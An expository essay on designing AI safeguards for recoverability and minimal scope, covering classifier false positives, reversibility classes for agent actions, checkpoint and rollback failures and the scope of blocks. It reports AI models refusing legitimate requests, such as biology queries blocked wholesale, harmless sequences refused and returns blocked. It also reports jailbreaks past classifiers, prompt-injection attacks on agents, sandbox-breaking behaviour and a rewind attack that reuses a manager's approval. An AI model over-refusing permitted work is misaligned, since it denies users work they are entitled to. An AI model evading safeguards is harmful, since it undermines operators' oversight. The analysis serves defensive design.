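# Recoverability and minimal scope as design principles for AI safety interventions

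## Safeguards make mistakes

In AI safety, a safeguard is any mechanism that stops, blocks, isolates or weakens an AI system or its output to prevent harm. Examples include a filter that holds back instructions for making a nerve agent, a rule that keeps a coding assistant out of the payroll files, and a government order that takes a model off the market. Safeguards also interfere with harmless work, and recoverability and minimal scope are two design principles that aim to limit the damage from these mistakes.

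Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and write text in reply to a request. Many now also work as agents, running commands, editing files and sending messages on a user's behalf.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act at seven places, listed here roughly from the making of a model to its use.

- The training data. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the text from which the model learns.
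- The model's internals. A model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and a small program called a probe can check those numbers for signs of harmful content. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined probes with other filters. Circuit breakers in language models, a kind of training that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output, belong here too.
- The request. A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, can judge whether a request falls in a forbidden category before the main model answers it.
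- The answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired a classifier for requests with a second one that checks the answer as it streams out. Perez and Sharma's later system checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had found ways past filters that saw the answer alone.
- An agent's actions. Software can check each command, file change or email before it takes effect. A sandbox limits in advance what the agent can reach, and a quarantine sets a suspect item aside for inspection.
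- The account. The AI company Anthropic offers one model under two names, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.
- The whole model. After a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) prompted US export controls, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable until the start of July 2026. They came back with a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

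If a safeguard blocks a request by mistake, one person goes without one answer, but every user loses access if it disables the whole model by mistake.

### Two kinds of error

A safeguard can act on something harmless (a false positive) or fail to act on something harmful (a false negative). In some fields both errors are hard to avoid because good and bad uses look alike. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and adds that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

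As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |

The classifier blocks about 5,950 requests in all, of which 950, or about 16%, are harmful. Roughly five blocks in six are therefore mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in 2,000. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common harmful requests are. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even this small error rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise the share of correct blocks only to about 17%. To raise it to half, the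 developer would have to cut wrong flags to about one harmless request in 10,500.

The classifier can still be useful, depending on the harm it prevents. It wrongly blocks a little over five requests for each of the 950 harmful ones it stops, which is well worth it to prevent a biological weapon but not to prevent a rude poem.

Real classifiers reach error rates of this order. Perez and Sharma's system refused 0.05% of production traffic, a figure that includes correct refusals. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give.

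Even when the average rate of mistakes is low, some users can encounter them much more often than others. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. But the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model, so a biologist would have triggered the safeguards constantly and a novelist hardly ever. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a safety margin, but for the person asking, these blocks are still false positives.

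Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said users wanted to rely less on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards several times. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that the company describes as equally strong. If that description is right, a better classifier could have provided the same protection without much of the earlier blocking.

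A low false positive rate means little by itself, because a safeguard that never fires has no false positives. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins, but also with 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 let every toxin pass and objected only once, to a harmless sequence containing invalid codes. The refusal rates for Sonnet and Opus understate how many toxins they might catch, because a model that engages with a toxin can still flag it. The difference between these two models is encouraging, because Opus refused slightly fewer toxins but made less than a fifth as many wrong refusals. A large drop in one kind of error therefore doesn't have to bring an equally large rise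 in the other.

How often a safeguard blocks legitimate actions depends on its settings as well as its model. *Parallax* (2026) tested a safeguard for agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as installing a package or sending an email. The safeguard blocked none of them in its default configuration and 18 at its strictest setting. Fourteen of those 18 blocks came from a classifier trained on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). The classifier labelled ordinary file changes and emails as attacks with a confidence score of 1.00, so a designer could not have used the score to separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Because the sample is small, the result of zero blocks in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

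Developers often stack several safeguards, and then the mistakes add up. If each layer can block by itself, and the layers err independently with false positive rates f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

*CivicShield* (2026) describes a seven-layer design for government chatbots and estimates that it would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries if any single layer could refuse a query. Each layer would need to wrongly flag only slightly more than 1% of legitimate queries, on average, to produce that total. The design instead lets a flag from one layer raise a risk score without triggering a refusal, which brings the estimate below 3%. Both figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on live traffic.

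### Three principles and an objection

Better classifiers reduce how often safeguards make mistakes, and three design principles reduce the harm each mistake does. Recoverability is how fully and quickly a safeguard's effects can be undone, and who can undo them. Minimal scope means that a safeguard affects only what it must stop. Graceful degradation means that a safeguard reduces service in steps that match the level of concern, instead of cutting it off all at once.

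In the invented example, the principles limit the harm from the 5,000 wrong blocks, not their number. If every flag permanently closed an account, up to 5,000 innocent customers would lose theirs. Sending each flagged request to a weaker model instead would give the same customers 5,000 somewhat worse answers.

The objection is that attackers will use whatever a safeguard leaves open. If a filter blocks one phrasing, they can try another, and if a ban lapses after an hour, they can wait. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic describes a version of this problem with Fable 5. The company had at first kept some safeguards invisible to users, because it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and so cause very few false positives. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made them visible. But visible safeguards are easier to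 work around, so the company warned that keeping them robust would mean more false positives until its classifiers improved. The statement gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, Anthropic told its customers that it would have to block more, despite strong commercial reasons not to.

### Precedents in engineering

Engineers faced these choices long before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for computer security, which *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* revisits. One of the two that matter most here is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. Minimal scope applies much the same idea to the safeguard itself.

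Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule grants it. The later review compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The original argument for the principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access usually causes wrongful permission, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

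Least privilege favours a narrow AI safeguard, but fail-safe defaults favour one that blocks uncertain cases, so the two principles can conflict. Anthropic took the second approach with biology when it launched Fable 5.

A more recent precedent is the software circuit breaker, which Michael Nygard popularised in the book *Release It* and which Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, sets out in code. It addresses a common failure in large computer systems. One program calls another over a network, the second program hangs, and the callers pile up waiting until they fail too. The breaker sits between the two and has three states:

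- Closed is the normal state. Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. A success sets the count back to zero.
- Open follows once the count reaches a threshold, which is five in Fowler's example. Every call now returns an error at once, and the struggling program gets a rest.
- Half-open follows after a waiting period. The breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if it fails, the waiting starts over.

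Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a more cautious version, which closes only after a set number of successes in a row and reopens on any failure. Fowler also wants operations staff to be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand, and suggests ways to carry on while one is open, such as queuing a card payment for later or showing slightly old data on a page. The design therefore includes recovery and some graceful degradation. AI safeguards often can't rely on a test like the breaker's trial call, because an attacker, unlike a broken server, may behave well on purpose until the restriction lifts.

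Recovery-oriented computing, a research project at Stanford and Berkeley that ran from 2001 to 2006, made the general case for repair. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable, and that designers should therefore put their effort into recovery. The argument rests on a standard formula for availability, the fraction of time that a system is up and able to do its job:

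availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair)

A system that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes an average of 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 / 1,010, or about 99.0%. Doubling the time between failures or halving the repair time raises this to about 99.5%. Both changes have the same effect because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, but halving the repair time may be far easier.

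Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gave further reasons to work on repair. In April 2002 the auction site eBay had a 280-minute outage that affected most of its services. A six-minute outage every week would have meant about the same availability over a year, but each would have affected far fewer users and probably made no news. Repair times are also easier to check than failure rates. Disk makers at the time quoted 120 years between failures, which only the largest customers could verify, while anyone can time a repair that takes hours. Similarly, a company that uses an AI safeguard can measure how long a wrongly blocked customer waits to get back to work, but it can't easily measure how often its classifier would miss an attack that nobody has tried yet.

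Fast repair requires some automation. The best availability achieved in practice, 99.999% for the US public telephone system, allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Fox notes in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* that no system can reach that level if people must take part in every operational decision. An appeals process in which a person reads each complaint will be slow for the same reason. Recovery can also fail, and Candea, Brown and colleagues (2004) recommended several lines of defence in *Recovery-oriented computing*.

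The analogy with servers fits false positives much better than false negatives. When a classifier wrongly blocks a customer's request, the effect is like a server crash, and a quick repair undoes most of the harm. But if it misses a request for help with a weapon, the attacker already has the answer, and fixing the classifier quickly doesn't change that.

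## What makes an effect reversible

A crashed server usually returns to its previous state when it restarts, so restart time is a good measure of recovery. For AI agents and their safeguards, speed is only part of recoverability, because an agent's actions, and some of the things a safeguard does to stop them, are harder to undo.

### Restoring and compensating

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration, meaning a return to the earlier state with nothing left over:

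- Somebody, or some program, recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
- Whoever took the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent mistakenly changes a price in a web shop from $40 to $4. The shop keeps a record of old prices and the agent is allowed to edit prices, so it can change the price back at once. If nobody has looked at the page, this restores the earlier state exactly. If a customer has already ordered at $4, the page shows $40 again but the order still stands.

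The shop can then only compensate, which means making up for an effect by a later act without removing it. It might cancel the order and send the customer a voucher. The gap between restoration and compensation can be tiny. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a common database program, and then deleted it. Ordinarily this restored the database, but when the table had numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal table afterwards. Few users would care. Still, the database was not quite in its earlier state, so the pair class creating a table as compensable. They use five classes in all:

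| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The conditions for exact restoration hold | Saving a change in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
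| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction without a copy, or anything else nobody can recall or compensate | Running an arbitrary database update | Never act without approval |

An action with several effects takes the class of the least recoverable one, and an unlabelled tool counts as R4. An operator may move some actions down to R1 by saving a copy first, but this never works for a disclosure. The classes measure recoverability and are a poor guide to danger. A birthday greeting to a customer is R4 because nobody can take it back once the customer has read it, while a refundable purchase might be R2 and still do serious harm before the refund arrives.

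Other authors classify effects differently. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes and counts an effect as reversible if the software running the agent can restore the affected object from a recent snapshot without outside coordination. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate apps through the screen, has separate classes for reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions. Its rollback dialog marks the effects it can't undo so that users don't rely on being able to reverse them.

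*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies a similar scheme to cases where a user changes their mind halfway through a task. If the agent has already booked a ticket that no longer fits, no planner can avoid the cancellation fee, but the agent can still keep the work that remains useful. The paper's method goes back only to the point just before the earliest booking or message that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with simulated tools, it matched the quality of starting over while discarding about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

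### A trial of the classes

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put the 333 tools that change nothing in R0. Of the remaining 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. These figures count tools in a catalogue, so they don't show how often agents do irreversible things.

The labels are also drafts, made with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 and gave ratings for 148, of which 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. This was not an independent check, since Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. The label that held up worst was R1 ("restorable"), which would let an agent act without asking. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, and Sufi moved 30 of them to a higher class. For R4,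 30 of 34 labels matched.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. A reviewer who counts every notification a change might trigger will find that almost every change involves outsiders, while the specification covers only the change itself, not incidental notifications.

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the points where a safeguard based on the classes would have paused to ask for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. They included 1,209 runs with no attack and 949 in which someone attacked the agent. Forty-seven of the attacks succeeded, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action.

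| Rule for asking approval | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every later call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. The guard accounts for the whole improvement from 18 to 29 catches. All 11 extra catches came from a simulated workplace chat, where fetching a web page can carry information to whoever runs the site. This result is a good argument for treating some "reads" as disclosures, but much weaker evidence for the finer distinctions between R1, R2 and R3.

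The classes also failed to reduce interruptions. Harmless runs averaged about 1.57 approval requests under both the session guard and the simpler rule about writing. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. Waghmare and Sufi then simulated saving a copy before certain file changes, so that those changes could be undone and no longer needed approval. This eliminated 14 requests in attacked runs and only one in harmless runs. All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what people would have approved or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

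### Later work

An undo can restore a file's earlier state and still do damage by erasing later work. In another set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, made a later edit to a different paragraph as a colleague might, and then tried several ways to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A more careful rule restored the copy only if the file had not changed since, so it left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

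The same thing happened in Git and SQLite. In Git, the documented way to undo the agent's commit is to step back one commit. After a colleague had committed on top of it, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch's history and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, deleting the agent's new table also deleted a row that somebody else had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only before and after would have passed. The tests were small and used invented files, and they did not include simultaneous edits, which would have made recovery harder.

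Later work can also depend on the mistake without touching it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, describe an assistant that looks for free meeting times and then sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to have been stale, software can easily roll back the search and run it again, but the invitations now refer to a time that the new search may not offer. Their system rolls back a single step only when it can pass four checks:

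- It can tell exactly which step failed (decidability).
- The restore point lies where the step had reached a complete handover (closure).
- Redoing the step would not reopen unrelated work (separability).
- The rules on outside effects allow it (controllability).

It also refuses if finished later work has used the step's output. When no restore point qualifies, it reruns the whole task.

The decisive test was to fill in a schedule. The restore function of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, never succeeded, while DART always did. DART repeated one step, compared with about 25 for a full rerun. An audit of 47 recovery attempts found no unsafe rollback among the 35 that DART allowed. But people had to write down the restore points and the rules on effects in advance, and the study covered only failures with an explicit signal, such as an error or a timeout.

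### Formal definitions

Research on automated planning has an older and more abstract definition, which Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, set out. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has preconditions, a set of facts it adds and a set it deletes, and it leads to the new state

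a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

An action a is reversible in a state s if some sequence of actions π leads back to s, so that π[a[s]] = s. It is uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same sequence undoes it in every state in the set where the action is possible.

Suppose a lamp has two controls. "Switch off" works only when the lamp is on, and "make sure it is on" works at any time. "Switch off" is uniformly reversible because the lamp must have been on before, so the other control always restores its earlier state. "Make sure it is on" is not uniformly reversible because it leaves the lamp on whether or not it was on before, and no single sequence of actions restores the earlier state in both cases. Overwriting a file has the same problem, which is why exact restoration requires a record of the earlier state.

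The definition makes the question precise, but answering it can take a lot of computation. Even if the reverse sequence is reasonably short, deciding whether an action is uniformly reversible in all states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The definition also doesn't cover who has permission to carry out the reverse sequence or what resources it requires.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a measure that could train an agent to avoid needless damage. At each step the agent receives the reward for its task minus β·d, where d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline state s′ and β sets how much that matters. An obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But that penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent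 that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. They proposed relative reachability, which averages over all possible states x how much harder each has become to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is how reachable x is from s, from 0 for impossible to 1.

Suppose there are ten vases, each intact or broken, which gives 1,024 possible states. While every vase is intact, an agent can reach all of them. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only 512, so the penalty is 0.5. Once it has broken all ten, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.999. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases. Relative reachability is clearly better, but in this example breaking the other nine vases adds no more to the penalty than breaking the first, although their owner would consider losing nine vases worse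 than losing one.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the agent has a reason to stop a diner from eating sushi, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. In simple grid worlds, combining this baseline with relative reachability avoided both behaviours.

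Restoring a whole file from a snapshot returns it to its starting state, which also erases any edits a colleague has made since. A better goal for an undo is the state the world would be in now if the mistaken action had never happened.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1. Before an agent acts, the system uses a hand-written list of which tools undo which to look for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action. A step with an exact inverse scores w, the list-writer's confidence in that entry. If the inverse works only under some condition, the step scores w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), so one with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 would score 0.855. Irreversible steps and outside side effects score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest step, so ten steps with the same small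 loss score the same as one. The system refuses any action that scores below 0.80.

The researchers tested this on six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Task performance improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the system blocked 150 of its attempts to process returns, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer wants.

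A comparison within the airline tasks also casts doubt on the successes. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so this version refused nearly every change the agent proposed. It gained 0.087, while the full system gained 0.080. So there is no evidence yet that the scoring does better than refusing almost everything. A high score also does not prove that recovery would work, because the system never carries out the reverse sequence.

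### Sagas and checkpoints

A long database transaction holds on to parts of the database and delays shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, between which other work can run. The database system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes the same idea for steps that run on separate services. If a program books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and the flight. Microsoft warns that the program must undo its work in every data store it touched. Because other work runs between the steps, other people may already have acted on a booking before it is cancelled, so a saga can't guarantee that compensation will restore the original state.

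Agent software more often relies on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent's state that an operator can return to. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context, meaning its conversation and what it has learned, from the state of the world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point, but how much of the world it can restore depends on what the agent did. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempts. Restoring both still does not reverse a payment that has reached a bank.

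*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make it repeat a payment. In the paper's example, an agent transfers $500 and then crashes. The software restores it from a checkpoint made before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays again. Banks catch accidental repeats by checking whether a retry carries the same reference number. But a language model writes its request afresh and may generate a new number, in which case the bank accepts the second payment. In a test with simulated services, all ten restored runs produced duplicates, and none of the ten runs without checkpoints did. Users had reported repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks surveyed, and none of the frameworks guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once.

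The usual fallback is to rerun everything. This is safe only if the repeated steps have no lasting effects on the outside world, although Yang and colleagues call a full rerun always safe.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call. If a restored agent repeats a call, it would receive the logged answer and the call would not run again. If it makes a different call, the system would block it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not yet tested an implementation. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since turned requirements of this kind into a machine-checked specification and measured five frameworks against it. Such work is still rare; *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 provide any rollback mechanism.

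One way around the problem is to delay the effect. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, suggests that an agent's emails should become drafts and its chat messages should wait in a queue until somebody reviews them. *Parallax* instead saves the current state before a destructive action. A draft protects against disclosure, which a saved copy can't do, but reviewing drafts takes time and delays urgent messages, and an agent that treats an email as sent when it is still a draft may write a confusing follow-up.

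Another way is to limit in advance what the agent can reach. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software for running agents. The software sorts effects into read-only, reversible, "agent-reversible" and irreversible. Agent-reversible means that the software can restore the agent's own state, although the effect may already be visible to the outside world. By default, an action needs no review if the software can undo it or if a person has already limited its reach. An agent may therefore send code to a shared repository that a person has named, even though nobody can recall the code afterwards. The narrow permission takes the place of the ability to undo the action, which shows that recoverability and minimal scope can partly substitute for each other.

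### The action and the safeguard

All these schemes classify what an agent does. A safeguard's own effects need the same scrutiny, because they can differ from the agent's action in how reversible they are, as these invented examples show.

| | Somebody can fully undo the block | The block causes lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody can undo the AI's action** | An agent edits a draft, and the safeguard holds the edit for review | An agent edits a draft, and the safeguard wipes its workspace, including unsaved work |
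| **Nobody can undo the AI's action** | An agent emails out a customer list, and the safeguard holds the email for an hour | An agent bids just before an auction closes, and the safeguard holds the bid |

Holding the email is easy to justify because a mistaken hold only delays it by an hour, while a leak is permanent. Wiping the workspace would do more lasting damage than the edit could, so it is hard to justify. In the auction, neither a wrong intervention nor a wrong failure to intervene can be undone, so the decision depends on how likely the safeguard is to be right.

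A simple calculation covers all four cases. Let p be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, H the harm that would remain after the best available recovery, and L the loss that remains after somebody lifts a wrongful block. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)L.

In the invented example of the classifier with 10 million requests, about 16% of the blocks were correct, so blocking was worthwhile only if H was more than about 5.3 times L. If a block is easier to undo, L is lower and a developer can justify blocking on weaker suspicion. The case for blocking is weaker when the action itself is easier to undo, because H is lower.

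Many safeguards look worse than expected when judged by the standards meant for agents. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and availability in R3, their category for actions that are hard to recover from. Suspending a customer's account falls in that category, so an agent would have to ask a person every time, but automated safeguards often suspend accounts without asking anyone.

### Who can undo it

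Waghmare and Sufi require that whoever took the action can also reverse it. That makes sense for an agent that has edited the wrong file. For a safeguard, the operator who imposed a block should be able to lift it, but the party it restricts usually should not. If a user can dismiss a warning with one click, so can an attacker who has taken over the user's account. If anyone can download the model, an attacker may even be able to remove the safeguard itself.

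Rewinding an agent can also be dangerous. Zheng and colleagues considered an employee who restores an agent to a moment just after a manager approved a sensitive action, then uses the same approval for something else. The attack worked in both attempts when the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals, because rewinding the agent doesn't rewind that list. Eisenach and colleagues likewise keep the record of permissions where the agent can't write to it, and have the software rather than the agent maintain the undo history.

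Users need to be able to reverse some effects themselves, because relying on the operator is slow and uncertain. It helps to let users recover their work without letting them lift the restriction. For example, if a safeguard stops an agent after it has written a report, the user could retrieve the report immediately, but only the operator could allow the agent to send it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent posts a colleague's salary in a chat channel and deletes the message a minute later, after twelve people have read it. The agent has restored the channel without anyone's help. Under the planning definition, whether the post was reversible depends on which facts the model includes. It was reversible if the model includes only the channel's contents, but not if it also includes what each person knows, because no action can then restore the earlier state.

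The classification schemes also differ on messages. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* lists a sent email as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put any message meant for outsiders in R4, but Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Both views can be right, depending on the content. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of someone's salary, so a scheme that classifies emails by tool rather than by content will misclassify one of these emails. A filter that removes a harmful answer after the user has read it has the same weakness as the deleted post.

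Suppose an agent is moving 200 invoices to a new system, deleting each original after copying it, and a safeguard stops it after 120. The operator can restart the agent, but that alone doesn't undo the effects of the stop. The company's records are now split between the two systems, and if the agent was stopped between copying and deleting, one invoice is in both. The software that Eisenach and colleagues describe logs each outside call before making it, which is enough to repair the agent's conversation after a sudden stop. But making the call and recording its result are separate operations, so a crash between them can leave the call's outcome unknown. The agent then has to check with the outside service or rely on calls that are safe to repeat.

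The operator could reduce the damage by letting the agent finish the current invoice before it stops, or by preparing a compensating action for every step, as in the saga pattern. But letting the agent finish is a bad idea if the current step is the harmful one. How reversible a stop is therefore depends on when it happens and how the agent organised its work.

As a final example, suppose a safeguard wrongly suspends a researcher's account at noon. A grant application is due at five, and the operator lifts the suspension at six, restoring every file and permission. The suspension still fails Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact restoration, because an outsider has acted on the change: the funder has closed the competition without this application. Zhai and colleagues leave lost time out of their model because it can't affect where an agent should roll back to. That is reasonable for their purpose,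 but here it would leave out the whole loss. The comparison that Krakovna and colleagues recommend counts the loss if the model of the world includes the deadline, because without the suspension the researcher could still have won the grant.

Only the funder can compensate for this, by accepting a late application, and the funder has no connection to the safeguard. Even if the operator lifted every wrongful suspension within two days, this researcher could still lose the grant. Developers assessing a safeguard's recoverability should therefore measure how long wrongful blocks last as well as how many the operator eventually lifts.

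## How narrow a safeguard can be

The damage from a wrongful block depends on how much it stops as well as how long it lasts. A safeguard designed for minimal scope would have held back the one suspicious file and left the account open, and the researcher who missed the grant deadline would have lost far less.

### A ladder of effects

Safeguards on AI models can take away anything from a few words to a whole model.

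| Rung | What users lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Span of text | A few words | A filter blanks out a phone number and leaves the rest of the answer |
| Answer | One reply | A classifier stops an answer about a nerve agent |
| Conversation | One thread | Claude ends an abusive chat |
| Topic | One subject, for every user | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked |
| User | One person's access | A company bans an account |
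| Organisation | Access for everyone at one customer | OpenAI cuts off a company from its cyber models |
| Model | Everyone's access | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 in June 2026 |

The order is rough, because blocking a topic affects many people slightly and a ban affects one person completely. Suppose a service has a million users who each send ten requests a day, and 2% of requests concern biology. Blocking biology for one hour stops about 8,300 requests, more than the 7,300 stopped by banning one user for two years, but most users would hardly notice the block.

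Duration is a second dimension, independent of the first. A provider can withdraw a whole model for an hour or close one account for good. The reporting template for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses both dimensions. The copy that the trading company eToro (2025) published ranges from measures against single items, such as labelling a post or showing it to fewer people, to measures against accounts. For accounts and services, it counts suspensions separately from terminations.

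Some measures are also narrower than their names suggest. When Anthropic bans someone from Claude for breaking its usage policy, that person can no longer use the model but can still log in to export their data.

### Inspection and effect

A safeguard's scope of inspection (how much it checks) can differ greatly from its scope of effect (how much it stops). An airport, for example, scans every bag but opens only a few. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes something similar for Claude. Several classifiers run at once during a conversation, each detecting one kind of harm, and the company then acts against particular web addresses or accounts.

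Narrowing what a safeguard blocks often requires inspecting more, because it takes information to distinguish harmful cases from similar harmless ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that this "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets the company study ways round its safeguards and close them. The requirement also applies to customers who never trigger a classifier. A safeguard that blocks one answer in 10,000 may therefore still intrude on everyone's privacy, so it makes sense to judge what a safeguard blocks separately from what it inspects.

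### Identifying the offender

How narrow a safeguard can be depends on how precisely it can identify offenders. It must treat people alike when it can't tell them apart, so to stop every offender it has to block every group that contains one. Suppose 1,000 people use a model through 50 companies, 20 people at each, and three people at three different companies are misusing it. A provider that can tell users apart can block just those three. If it can tell only companies apart, it has to block all 60 people at those three companies, and if it can't tell anyone apart, it has to block all 1,000.

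The limit is less strict for a provider that can accept some misses, since it can leave doubtful groups alone. A provider can also block a harmful request without knowing who sent it, if a classifier detects the request. Even a provider that can identify an offender may still choose to block more than it has to.

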